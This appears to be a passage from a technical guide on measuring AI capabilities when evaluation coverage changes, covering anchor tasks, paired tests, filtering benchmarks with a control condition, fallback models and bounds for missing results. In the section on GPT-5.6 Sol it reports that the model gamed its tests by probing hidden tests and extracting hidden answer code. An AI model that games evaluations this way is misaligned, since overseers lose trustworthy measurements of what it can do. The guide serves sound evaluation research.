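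The repaired gate can still fail to notice a check that runs but no longer detects anything. Jeon mentions one detector that was working by a margin of only 0.000177 percentage points, and the gate would not have blocked the release if that detector had stopped working. An AI evaluation has the same gap, because a complete task count does not show that the tasks still require the capability. The case comes from one anonymous system that outsiders cannot inspect, so it explains how the failure happens but not how often.

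An evaluator who borrows the third verdict, "unable to determine," can safely count it as a failure only when failure is not the reassuring result, as in a release gate. In a test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, however, failures make the model look safe, so counting crashed runs as failures would hide a danger. The report should list undetermined results in their own column, and a decision that depends on the missing tasks should wait until they have run.

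The same three-way division is useful within a task. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, studied skills, the written instructions that developers give agents for jobs such as editing spreadsheets. They turned the instructions into a list of expected behaviours and labelled each one as passed, failed or not covered in a run. For example, if the agent never added a calculated value to a spreadsheet, the run could not show whether it would follow a rule about using formulas. Across five combinations of agent and model, runs covered only 39% to 46% of the expected behaviours on average. Because the list came from the instructions rather than the runs, behaviours that never arose still counted towards the total.

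### Tasks that another model answers

Some AI services hand certain requests to a different model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Claude Fable 5 with what Anthropic calls fallback, in which the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer messages that a safety filter flags. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, a combination of ten benchmarks, so the score reflects answers from both models.

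The share of tasks that trigger fallback varies between tests. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, its benchmark of professional work, and on 9% in Humanity's Last Exam, which includes many science questions. An average across benchmarks can hide a much larger effect in one field. According to the article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once accepting fallback answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered more than a third of the GPQA Diamond questions.

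The fallback answers count as lost coverage if the claim is about Fable 5's own knowledge of science, because they are not valid runs for that claim. They belong in the score if the claim is about the service that customers receive. Anthropic can adjust its filters at any time, so the share of fallback answers may change even if the tasks and the model's name stay the same.

The answer text may not reveal the switch to a fallback model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to find it in a separate log entry. Inspect records which model produced each response, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. Without fallback, a refusal typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure, but evaluators can set Inspect to report an error instead. Anthropic uses fallback for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 as well as Fable 5.

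### Estimating coverage from the gap and the anchors

Counting missing runs and fallback answers shows which runs were valid. The evaluator can then estimate how many of the valid tasks still require the capability by comparing the normal score with the score in the removal condition.

In the 100-task illustration, the removal score was 18% in the earlier round and 54% in the later one, assuming that the system fails every required task without the capability and does just as well as before on the others. Subtracting the removal score *R* from the normal score *S* leaves only the passes on required tasks:

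Gap = S − R = w·p

As in the mixture formula, *w* is the share of required tasks and *p* is the pass rate on them. The gap was 58 − 18 = 40 points in the earlier round and 74 − 54 = 20 points in the later one. It would have halved if the number of required tasks had halved, but also if the system had become half as good at them. Both explanations fit all four scores:

| Illustration | Required tasks passed | Other tasks passed | Normal score | Removal score |
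|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage fell: earlier round | 40 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 58% | 18% |
| Coverage fell: later round | 20 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 74% | 54% |
| Capability fell: earlier round | 40 of 42 | 18 of 58 | 58% | 18% |
| Capability fell: later round | 20 of 42 | 54 of 58 | 74% | 54% |

The uncertainty comes from tasks that the system fails both with and without the capability. In the earlier round there were 42 of these, and the scores do not show which of them require the capability. The 40 tasks that the system passed only with the capability must require it, and the 18 that it passed without the capability cannot. The number of tasks that require the capability was therefore between 40 and 82 in the earlier round, and between 20 and 46 in the later one.

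Anchor tasks can settle the question because every one of them requires the capability in both rounds. Suppose the system passes half of the anchors each time. This fits the first explanation, since under the second its pass rate should have fallen from about 95% to 48%. The anchors also supply the missing value of *p*, so the evaluator can divide the gap by it:

- Earlier round: w = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8
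- Later round: w = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4

The estimate is accurate only if the anchors are about as hard as the required tasks in the main set. If they are harder and the system passes only 40% of them, the same calculation gives 1.0 and 0.5 for the two rounds, which are both too high. The 1.0 is clearly wrong, because 18 tasks did not require the capability. If the anchors are easier and the system passes 80%, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.25, which are too low. In both cases, the estimate falls by half, so an evaluator can trust the direction and relative size of a change more than the estimates themselves.

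Even the relative change will be wrong if the difference in difficulty changes between rounds. A newer model might learn the answers to the easier required tasks first, leaving the harder ones. If the system passed only 40% of the 40 tasks that remain, the gap would be 16 points. Dividing by the anchors' 50% would give an estimate of 32 required tasks instead of 40.

Using more anchors also makes the estimate more precise. If the system passes 25 of 50, a 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 36% to 64%. Even if the gap were exact, the estimate for the later round could range from 31% to 55%. With 100 passes on 200 anchors, that range would be about 35% to 46%.

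Finally, the anchors must still require the capability. Evaluators should keep them private and run them in the removal condition every time. If the system has learned some of the answers, its anchor pass rate will be too high and the coverage estimate will be too low.

### Comparing the same tasks between rounds

An evaluator can detect a smaller change by comparing results task by task instead of comparing total scores. Suppose a system passes 18 of 100 tasks in the removal condition, and a newer version passes 27. If the evaluator treats these as results from two separate sets of tasks, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if nothing had changed.

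The tasks are the same in both rounds, however, so the evaluator can look only at those whose result changed. Suppose nine tasks newly pass without the capability and none goes from a pass to a fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of all nine going the same way would be the chance of nine heads or nine tails in nine coin tosses:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁹ = 2/512 ≈ 0.004

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. It gives a different answer if individual task results are unstable. If 19 tasks newly passed and ten newly failed, the removal score would also rise from 18% to 27%, but the p-value would be about 0.14.

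The calculation assumes that the tasks change independently. If all nine came from one website that the developer added to the training data, their changes are closer to one event than nine. The evaluation would still lose coverage on those tasks, but this would be weak evidence that the other tasks are at risk. The evaluator should therefore read the tasks that changed as well as count them.

Each task also needs a valid result in both rounds, because otherwise a crash in one round could look like a change in the agent. *Async-RBench* (2026) follows this rule when it compares agents under two conditions, and it never counts a missing score as zero.

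### A monitoring procedure

Some checks are easy enough to run every time, while others are needed only after a change. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point.

| What to run | When | What should raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the valid results with the full list of task definitions | Every round | A task is missing without a recorded reason, or more tasks are missing than a limit set in advance |
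| Check which model answered and whether it received the necessary input | Every round | Another model answered, the input did not arrive, or either share has changed |
| Run the anchors with and without the capability | Every round | The system passes anchors without the capability, or its normal pass rate falls clearly |
| Run every task in the removal condition | With each new model, and after changes to the tools, instructions or tasks | More tasks newly pass than newly fail, with a paired p-value below 0.005 |
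| Run a null agent and the reference solutions | After changes to the environment or checker, and monthly for tasks that rely on outside services | The null agent passes, or a reference solution fails |
| Tell an agent to pass by any route it can find | With each more capable model, and after changes to the harness | The agent earns credit through a shortcut |

The limit of 0.005 is stricter than the usual 0.05 because the evaluator will repeat the test. Twelve independent tests a year at 0.05 could give up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with about 6% at 0.005. If no tasks newly fail, it takes at least nine new passes to trigger the alarm. A small loss of coverage can therefore go undetected in one round, so the evaluator should also compare each round with the first, in case coverage is shrinking by a few tasks each time.

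The combination of alarms helps identify the cause. If the removal score rises while the anchors stay the same, the tasks have probably stopped requiring the capability. If the anchors fall while the removal score stays the same, either the system has become worse or its input is not arriving, and the delivery records can show which.

The monitoring software itself needs testing. Jeon recommends trying any such check on a run in which nothing executes, since such a run should never pass. An evaluator can also replace nine required tasks with versions that include the answer in their text. If the system can read those answers, the paired test should raise an alarm.

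## Removing the tasks that fail a control

Once an evaluator knows which tasks a system can pass without the capability under test, the obvious remedy is to delete them. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several benchmarks built this way. For MMStar, the designers chose the final set by hand after this kind of filtering. For MMMU-Pro, they started from an older benchmark, MMMU, and removed the questions that text-only models could answer.

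Deletion works fairly well if systems never guess correctly. In the later round of the 100-task illustration, the system passed 54 tasks without the capability. Deleting them leaves the 40 tasks that require the capability and six that do not, which stay in the test because the system fails them anyway. The system passes 20 of these 46 tasks, or 43%. Its true pass rate on the 40 tasks that require the capability is 50%, so 43% is much closer than the original score of 74%.

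Systems often guess correctly on multiple-choice questions, so removing the tasks that fail a control also removes some that do require the capability. The tasks that remain are no longer typical.

### The B-Clean procedure

Asadi and colleagues propose a deletion procedure called B-Clean for comparing a chosen group of models on an existing benchmark. It has four steps:

1. Run every model in the group on the whole benchmark without the images.
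2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the deleted questions and any training questions the benchmark has, then delete whatever else it can answer.
4. Run the group on the remaining questions with the images.

They applied the procedure to three models and three benchmarks, leaving out the third step. Each model had answered between 32% and 50% of the questions correctly without images. They kept only the questions that all three models had gotten wrong, which removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

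| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed in first place on all three benchmarks, but the other two models swapped places on MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that answers given without the images had distorted the original rankings. The new order is somewhat uncertain, since the two models are only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro. But GPT-5.1's original eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro disappeared, which is harder to attribute to chance.

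### Deletion by chance

Suppose every question in a benchmark requires the image, so that a model without it can only guess. With *m* options per question and *n* models that guess independently, the share of questions that B-Clean would delete is:

Share deleted = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

| Models in the group | Five options | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 57.8% | 87.5% |
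| 5 | 67.2% | 76.3% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 94.4% | 99.9% |

Guessing by three models would remove about half the questions from a sound five-option benchmark. The five-option figures apply to MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and the four-option figures apply to MMMU-Pro. Guessing would remove even more questions if some had fewer options.

Real models don't guess independently, because they learn from similar text and tend to favour the same answers. If all three models always made the same guess, they would delete only 20% of the sound five-option questions. The B-Clean results show some overlap in which questions the models answered correctly without images. If each model's correct answers had been independent of the others', about 219 questions would have survived on MicroVQA, 354 on MedXpertQA-MM and 251 on MMMU-Pro, but the actual numbers were 240, 514 and 428. However, some questions can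 be answered from their wording, and several models will get those right, so the overlap doesn't measure how similar the guesses were.

These two extremes give a rough range for how many sound questions B-Clean deleted from MicroVQA, where a sound question is one that all three models could only guess at without the image. If the guesses were independent, the 240 surviving questions are 51.2% of the sound ones, so there were about 469. If the guesses were identical, the survivors are 80%, so there were 300. Lucky guesses would then have deleted between 60 and 229 sound questions. The number of deleted questions is therefore a poor estimate of how many can be answered without the image.

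### Why the remaining questions are unusual

GPT-5.1 answered 37 of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, even with the images. Guessing at random among five options would get about 48 right. A random guesser would score 37 or lower about 4% of the time, so bad luck is possible, but the way B-Clean selects questions is a more likely cause.

Suppose a question describes a patient with a fever and a cough, shows a chest X-ray and asks for the diagnosis. A model without the X-ray will probably choose pneumonia. B-Clean deletes the question if that is the right answer and keeps it if the X-ray shows something else. The remaining questions therefore include an unusually large share whose wording points to a wrong answer, and a model that relies partly on the wording will do worse on them than a model that guesses at random.

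In the illustration below, 1,000 five-option questions all require the image. The wording of each question makes one option look most likely, and that option is right in 200 cases, the number expected by chance. Models A and B can both read half of the images. When A cannot read an image, it picks the option the wording suggests, while B picks at random. The evaluator runs A without the images and deletes the 200 questions it gets right.

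| Illustration | All 1,000 questions | The remaining 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, used for the deletion | 600 right (60%) | 400 right (50%) |
| Model B, not used for the deletion | 600 right (60%) | 480 right (60%) |

The two models are equally good at reading images, but A now appears worse. If A could not read images at all, it would score 0% on the remaining questions instead of 20%. The usual chance level therefore no longer applies to a model whose own answers determined which questions were deleted.

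B-Clean also seems to remove questions that are easy with the image. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with the images and 456 without them, so it got at least 185 right only with the image. If it answered the same way in both runs with images, at most 37 of those questions are still in the benchmark. That would mean B-Clean removed at least 80% of them, because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

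Questions with a faulty answer key tend to stay in the benchmark. If a model works out the true answer from the wording but the key lists a different one, the model appears to have failed without the image, so the question is kept. If a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 50 such errors, and deletion removes 700 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 17%.

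### Deletion by a model outside the comparison

An evaluator can avoid penalising the ranked models for their own guesses by using a different model to choose which questions to delete. Liu, Ma and colleagues did this in *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (2026) with nine benchmarks meant to require both sight and hearing. They ran Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, which can process video but not sound, 16 times on each question. In most of the benchmarks, they deleted a question if any of the 16 answers was right.

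A rule that removes every question the model answers correctly at least once in 16 attempts is very strict. A model that guessed at random each time would get a four-option question right at least once 99% of the time, so the rule would remove almost every sound question. In practice, 237 of the 1,197 questions in the Daily-Omni benchmark remained. The model probably kept giving the same wrong answer to many of them.

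When Liu and colleagues tested the model again on those 237 questions, still without sound, it scored 1.77%, compared with 54.57% on the full benchmark. A closely related model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, was not used to decide which questions to delete, but its score still fell from 53.64% to 1.05%. The two models evidently make many of the same mistakes. Filtering with a model outside the comparison is therefore not enough if that model is closely related to one being ranked.

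The experiment also shows that a task can remain after the deletions without requiring the capability. On another benchmark, Video-Holmes, the model answered 33% of the remaining questions correctly without sound, although it had failed each of them 16 times during screening. Luck cannot explain such a large difference. Liu and colleagues used the same answer checker and processed the videos the same way, so some other difference between the two sets of runs must have mattered. They acknowledge that a model's failure on a question during screening does not prove that the question requires sound.

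They also exempted two benchmarks from their rule. They kept all 376 questions they had selected from a counting benchmark, because a smaller set would have given unstable scores. They kept another benchmark whole because some of its answer options were sound recordings, which the model could not process.

### When the group of models changes

Under B-Clean, adding one model changes the test for every other model. If a fourth model guessed independently on the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, B-Clean would remove about 48 of them, and more if the model could answer some from their wording. The first three models would then need new scores on the remaining 192. Repeating the procedure with the same group could also give a different test, because the models' answers vary from run to run. Asadi and colleagues therefore treat B-Clean scores as a comparison within one group, and advise against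 comparing them with the scores of models outside it.

A newer model may also be able to answer questions that every model in the group failed. This can happen quickly. Despite MMMU-Pro's filtering, the three models in the B-Clean experiment answered nearly half of its questions without the images.

### Repeated runs with a threshold

Deleting a task after one pass in the control condition makes the result depend heavily on luck. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold instead. It tests methods for writing skills, which are instructions for agents, so its tasks should be hard to complete without a skill. It has 20 tasks, each in several versions, for 100 versions in total. An agent tried each version ten times without a skill, and the version qualified only if the agent passed at most five times. To confirm that the version was possible, an agent also had to pass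 it at least once with a skill written by a person.

With a threshold like this, few sound multiple-choice questions would be removed because of lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random each time among five options has only a 0.6% chance of being right more than five times out of ten. With four options the chance is 2%, but with yes/no questions it is 38%, so those need a higher threshold.

A threshold of one half is lenient for agent tasks, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing. A task that an agent could complete 40% of the time without the skill would still meet the condition in about five out of six checks, even though it benefits from the skill but does not require it. In the main experiment, the agent passed 10.2% of the time without skills and 74.5% of the time with the human-written ones, so most of its successes depended on them. On the information-retrieval tasks,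 however, it passed 28.3% of the time without skills and 55.0% with them, so it kept about half of its score without them.

Zhong and colleagues also checked that a task was easy in general before they excluded it, by making similar versions, rewording the instructions and trying unusual cases. One candidate task asked an agent to find the fake references in a bibliography. They added posters and blog posts, which are harder to look up than academic papers, but the agent could still do the task without a skill, so they excluded it. These checks make an evaluator less likely to discard a good task because of one easy example.

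The 64-point difference between the agent's results with and without skills is probably larger than skills would produce on an ordinary selection of tasks. Zhong and colleagues picked tasks on which skills had helped, and revised both the tasks and the human-written skills to suit their benchmark.

### Training on the test set

Although training a model on a benchmark's test questions is normally cheating, Brown and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers do it before release to find patterns that other models could exploit. They divide the questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth, so it is never tested on a question whose answer it has seen. They repeat this with each part left out in turn.

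The result is a score for each question, which for a multiple-choice question is the probability that the model assigns to the right option. This score is less sensitive to luck than a single pass or failure, because a model with no information about the answer assigns about 25% to each of four options, whichever one is right.

Comparing scores before and after training separates what the model already knew from what it learned from the benchmark. On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms shown in videos, training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Over half of the answers to the counting questions were "2", and objects such as dishwashers are nearly always the same size. On MMMU, training hardly changed the score (34.2% before, 33.6% after), although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Models seem to answer those questions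 from general knowledge, which this method is not designed to detect. Evaluators should therefore use it alongside a normal rerun without images.

Brown and colleagues then tested whether deleting suspicious questions works better than deleting the same number at random, which controls for the deletion itself. For VSI-Bench, they wrote rules for each type of question, such as removing questions about objects close to the average size for their kind. The rules removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. They also tried an automatic method that repeatedly removes the highest-scoring questions and rescores the rest. The table shows how much a model trained on similar questions gained from seeing the video.

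| Method of deletion | Share deleted | Score with video minus score without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 points |
| Random | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 points on average |
| Automatic, within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 points |
| Hand-written rules | 54% | 16.7 points |

The choice of questions made a difference for this model. Under the hand-written rules, its score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video but only from 57.1% to 48.7% with it, so the gain from the video grew. The gain also grew for Cambrian-S, from 19.2 to 26.0 points, whereas after random deletion it was 19.4. The effect was smaller for the other five models, and for one of them the gain shrank by half a point.

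On MMMU, deleting selected questions worked no better than deleting questions at random. When the researchers removed the 100 questions that training had made easiest to answer, the gain from the images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random deletions of the same size, the gain ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 points. Without this comparison, an evaluator might have mistaken the increase for an improvement in the test.

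Even successful deletion can change what a test covers. On VSI-Bench, the hand-written rules removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so Brown and colleagues released the shortened version as a separate benchmark. Deletion can also create new patterns. For example, if designers remove most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", a model could learn to avoid that answer. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their test on the shortened benchmark, but they advise designers to repeat the test before releasing one.

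Which questions get deleted also depends on the method used to find them. Brown and colleagues compared their language model with a simpler statistical model. The language model selected 200 questions and the statistical model selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists. Random selection from the whole benchmark would have produced an overlap of about 39. The two methods ranked questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the disagreement still means that there is no single correct list of questions to delete.

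### Rewriting or labelling the tasks

Designers can often repair a task instead of deleting it. If a model can guess the size of a dishwasher without seeing it, the designers can ask about objects whose sizes vary more, such as ceiling lights. Repairing tasks keeps the number of tasks and the range of subjects the same. But the designers have to run the controls again on the rewritten task, and its results are not directly comparable with those of the original.

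The most cautious option is to keep every task and publish it labeled with how often each model passed it without the capability. Brown and colleagues describe a similar approach to testing whether one sentence follows from another. An earlier team trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence, and used its results to divide the test into easy and hard questions.

With labels, an evaluator can add a model's results without changing the test for other models. Readers can also see which tasks each model could pass without the capability, and apply a stricter or more lenient threshold than the evaluator did. However, labels do not remove the selection effect, because a score on only the tasks that a model failed without the capability has the same bias as a B-Clean score. The evaluator should therefore also report results for the whole set, including the difference between the normal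 score and the score in the removal condition, which does not depend on selecting tasks by their results.

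## Comparing scores when coverage has changed

In the 100-task illustration, the score rose from 58% to 74%, even though the system passed half of the tasks that required the capability in both rounds. A company that needs exactly this work done can fairly say that the system now does more of it, but a researcher tracking the capability should conclude that it hasn't changed.

An evaluator can ask at least three questions about the later round:

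- How many of the tasks does the system pass by any route? It passes 74%.
- How many of the required tasks does it pass? It passes 50%.
- How often does it pass when it uses the capability? The score cannot answer this, because the evaluator first has to find those runs in the records.

Answers to the last question are hard to compare between systems because each system's behaviour determines which of its runs count, as in the example of the hostile emails.

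### Choosing the question in advance

In a clinical trial, some patients stop taking the drug, add another medicine or die before the end. The estimate of how well the drug works depends on how researchers count these patients. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) recommends settling this before the trial by defining an *estimand*, a precise description of the effect that the researchers want to estimate. It describes five strategies for handling *intercurrent events*, which happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. Each strategy has a counterpart in capability evaluations. In the table, the event in the evaluation is that an agent opens an answer file that the evaluator should have hidden.

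| Strategy | Example from a trial | Counterpart in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's result whether or not they took extra medicine | Count the pass |
| Composite | Count stopping the drug because of side effects as a failed treatment | Count the run as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if no extra medicine had been available | Estimate the result if the file had been hidden |
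| While on treatment | Measure symptoms only up to the patient's death | Score only the work done before the agent opened the file |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would tolerate the new drug | Study only tasks on which neither system would open the file |

The hypothetical strategy is easier to apply in evaluations than in clinical research. An evaluator can often remove the file and run the task again, but clinical researchers must rely on strong assumptions because they cannot treat the same patient again without the extra medicine.

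The principal stratum strategy is also easier in evaluations than in clinical trials. A trial patient typically gets only one of the treatments, so researchers have to infer how the patient would have responded to the other. An evaluator can run two systems on the same tasks, each with and without the capability, and look for tasks that neither passes without it. ICH warns against comparing patients who stayed on one drug with those who stayed on the other as a substitute for this strategy, because the two groups may contain different kinds of patients.

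ICH also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data, meaning data that researchers needed but did not collect. Whether a result is missing depends on the question. When a fallback model answers, for example, the result is missing for a question about Claude Fable 5 alone but not for one about the whole service. The guideline recommends recording why data are missing, since a patient "lost to follow-up" may have quit because the drug did not work. Similarly, a "connection error" in an evaluation may have occurred because the agent disabled its own network.

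### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

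METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On its usual test setup, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how METR scores such runs.

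| Runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What can the model complete within the rules, given how it behaves? |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | What could it complete if it did not cheat? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | What can it get past the checker by any route? |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which corresponds to the composite strategy. This is a sensible measure of how much honest work a user can expect. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly. The method also still counts a run as a success if the cheating goes undetected.

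Counting cheating as success is the treatment policy strategy. It gives a result of over 270 hours, which reflects both skill at software work and skill at finding flaws in the test. That result is also well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

Discarding the runs attempts the hypothetical strategy. It works only if the discarded runs would, without cheating, have gone about as well as the remaining runs on similar tasks. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining runs would make it look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again to answer the hypothetical question properly.

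METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The choice between them affects how Sol ranks against other models. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but an estimate of 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

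### Splitting a change in score

When the evaluator has estimates for both rounds, a formula can divide a change in score between coverage and capability. As before, *w* is the share of required tasks, *p* the pass rate on them and *b* the pass rate on the rest. The symbol Δ means the later value minus the earlier one, and "mean" is the average of the two rounds:

ΔS = Δw·(mean p − mean b) + mean w·Δp + (1 − mean w)·Δb

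The three terms are the effects of the change in the mix of tasks, of the change in the pass rate on required tasks, and of the change in the pass rate on the others. In the 100-task illustration, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while *p* stays at 0.5 and *b* at 0.9:

ΔS = −0.4 × (0.5 − 0.9) + 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.16

All 16 points therefore come from lost coverage. The table compares this with two other cases in which *b* also stays at 0.9.

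| Illustration | Required share | Pass rate on required tasks | Change in score | Part from coverage | Part from capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage falls | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.5 | +16 | +16 | 0 |
| The system improves | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.7 | +16 | 0 | +16 |
| Coverage falls and the system gets worse | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 0.4 | +12 | +18 | −6 |

In the last case, the score rises by 12 points although the system has become worse at the capability.

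Using the averages avoids an arbitrary choice between the earlier and later values. In that last case, the coverage part would be 16 points with the earlier pass rate, 20 with the later one, and 18 with the average.

The formula's accuracy depends on the estimates used in it, which have to come from controls and anchor tasks. If the evaluator estimates *p* from 50 anchors in each round and the system passes about half of them, the part from capability is uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, even if *w* is exact. This assumes the results in the two rounds are independent. Comparing the same anchors task by task can reduce the uncertainty if the results are stable.

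*p* can also change because the mix of required tasks has changed, even if the system's capability hasn't. Suppose the 80 required tasks in the earlier round include 40 easy ones, which the system passes 70% of the time, and 40 hard ones, which it passes 30% of the time. If the newer system learns the answers to the easy ones, only the hard ones still require the capability, and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The formula then attributes −12 points to capability, although the system still passes 30% of the hard tasks. The evaluator can catch this by comparing pass rates on the tasks that require the capability in both rounds, which here are the 40 hard ones.

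### Bounds for undetermined results

Suppose the 100-task evaluation has a third round in which 80 tasks give valid results and 20 are undetermined. The system passes 48 of the 80, so the reported score is 60%. If it would have failed all 20 of the others, its score on the full set would be 48%. If it would have passed them all, the score would be 68%. In general, with *P* passes and *U* undetermined results among *N* tasks:

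P/N ≤ full score ≤ (P + U)/N

The reported score rose from 58% in the earlier round, when every task gave a result, to 60%. The true change could be anything from −10 to +10 points, depending on the 20 undetermined tasks. The system would need to pass at least 11 of them to beat its earlier score. ICH uses the term "tipping point analysis" for finding the point at which a conclusion would change. Readers can then see what they would have to believe about the missing results. If the undetermined tasks are like the valid ones, the system would pass about 12 and the improvement would be real. If they are all required tasks, which it passes half of the time, it would pass about ten and there would be no improvement.

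These bounds cover only the uncertainty from the missing results. If the 100 tasks are a sample from a larger set of possible tasks, there is also sampling error. The 95% confidence interval is about 38% to 58% for 48 passes in 100 tasks, and about 58% to 76% for 68 passes. A cautious range covering both sources of uncertainty would be about 38% to 76%.

Some evaluators publish enough information for readers to calculate the bounds themselves. The original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems, had 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, with three problems marked incorrect because of repeated connection failures. Without those failures, it could have scored anywhere from 19% to 25%. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem, but eight of its runs had connection errors and were generally counted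 as wrong. Its upper bound is therefore 19%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's lower bound, so the comparison between the two models is much less certain than it appears from their scores.

Because DeepSeek-V3.2 had so many connection errors on the easier tiers, Epoch AI handled them differently. It took a random sample of 100 problems and retried each one until it finished. This made the score less precise but avoided favouring problems that happened to run without connection errors.

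An evaluator can sometimes narrow the bounds by looking at what happened before a crash. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) compares a company database before and after an agent's run to see whether the agent made an unauthorised, irreversible change. If the agent made such a change and then crashed, the run counts as damage, because the crash does not undo the change. If it crashed without making one, the run counts as damage only in the worst-case bound.

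### Testing other scoring rules

Bounds show the most extreme possibilities, while a *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. ICH recommends changing one assumption at a time, because otherwise it is hard to tell which one changed the result.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested whether small prompt differences affect Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, when it repairs software. The experiment compared a reference setup with four altered ones, running each of 231 tasks four times in every setup. The estimand was the difference between an altered setup and the reference in the share of runs that solved each task, averaged over tasks. Nguyen fixed the estimand and the main analysis before any results existed.

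The largest difference came from a setup that removed the model's earlier reasoning from its later prompts. Its solve rate was 2.06 points lower than the reference's (p = 0.11). But 11.5% of its runs ended unsolved at the agent's five-minute limit, compared with 1.8% in the reference. When Nguyen treated the timed-out runs as missing instead of failed, the difference shrank to 1.25 points (p = 0.34).

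The figure of 2.06 points is the better answer if the time limit is part of how people will use the agent. Removing the reasoning lengthened the average run from 78 to 137 seconds, so the timeouts were probably an effect of the change, and leaving them out hides some of that effect. In ICH's terms, a sensitivity analysis should keep the question the same, but treating timeouts as missing changes it to something closer to how the agent would do without a time limit.

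Two other analyses dealt with 24 jobs that Nguyen had rerun once each after faults such as a lack of memory stopped them. One analysis counted the affected runs as unsolved in the altered setup, and the other counted them as unsolved in the reference. No p-value fell below 0.05, so the experiment found no clear effect under any of these rules. It could still have missed a moderate effect, because the intervals include drops of up to 5.1 points.

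Nguyen also examined all 75,606 requests in the experiment to see how many each alteration had changed. Three of the alterations changed 85% to 90% of the requests in their runs, but the fourth changed only 21%. The lack of a clear effect is weaker evidence about the fourth alteration, since most of its requests were the same as they would have been in the reference.

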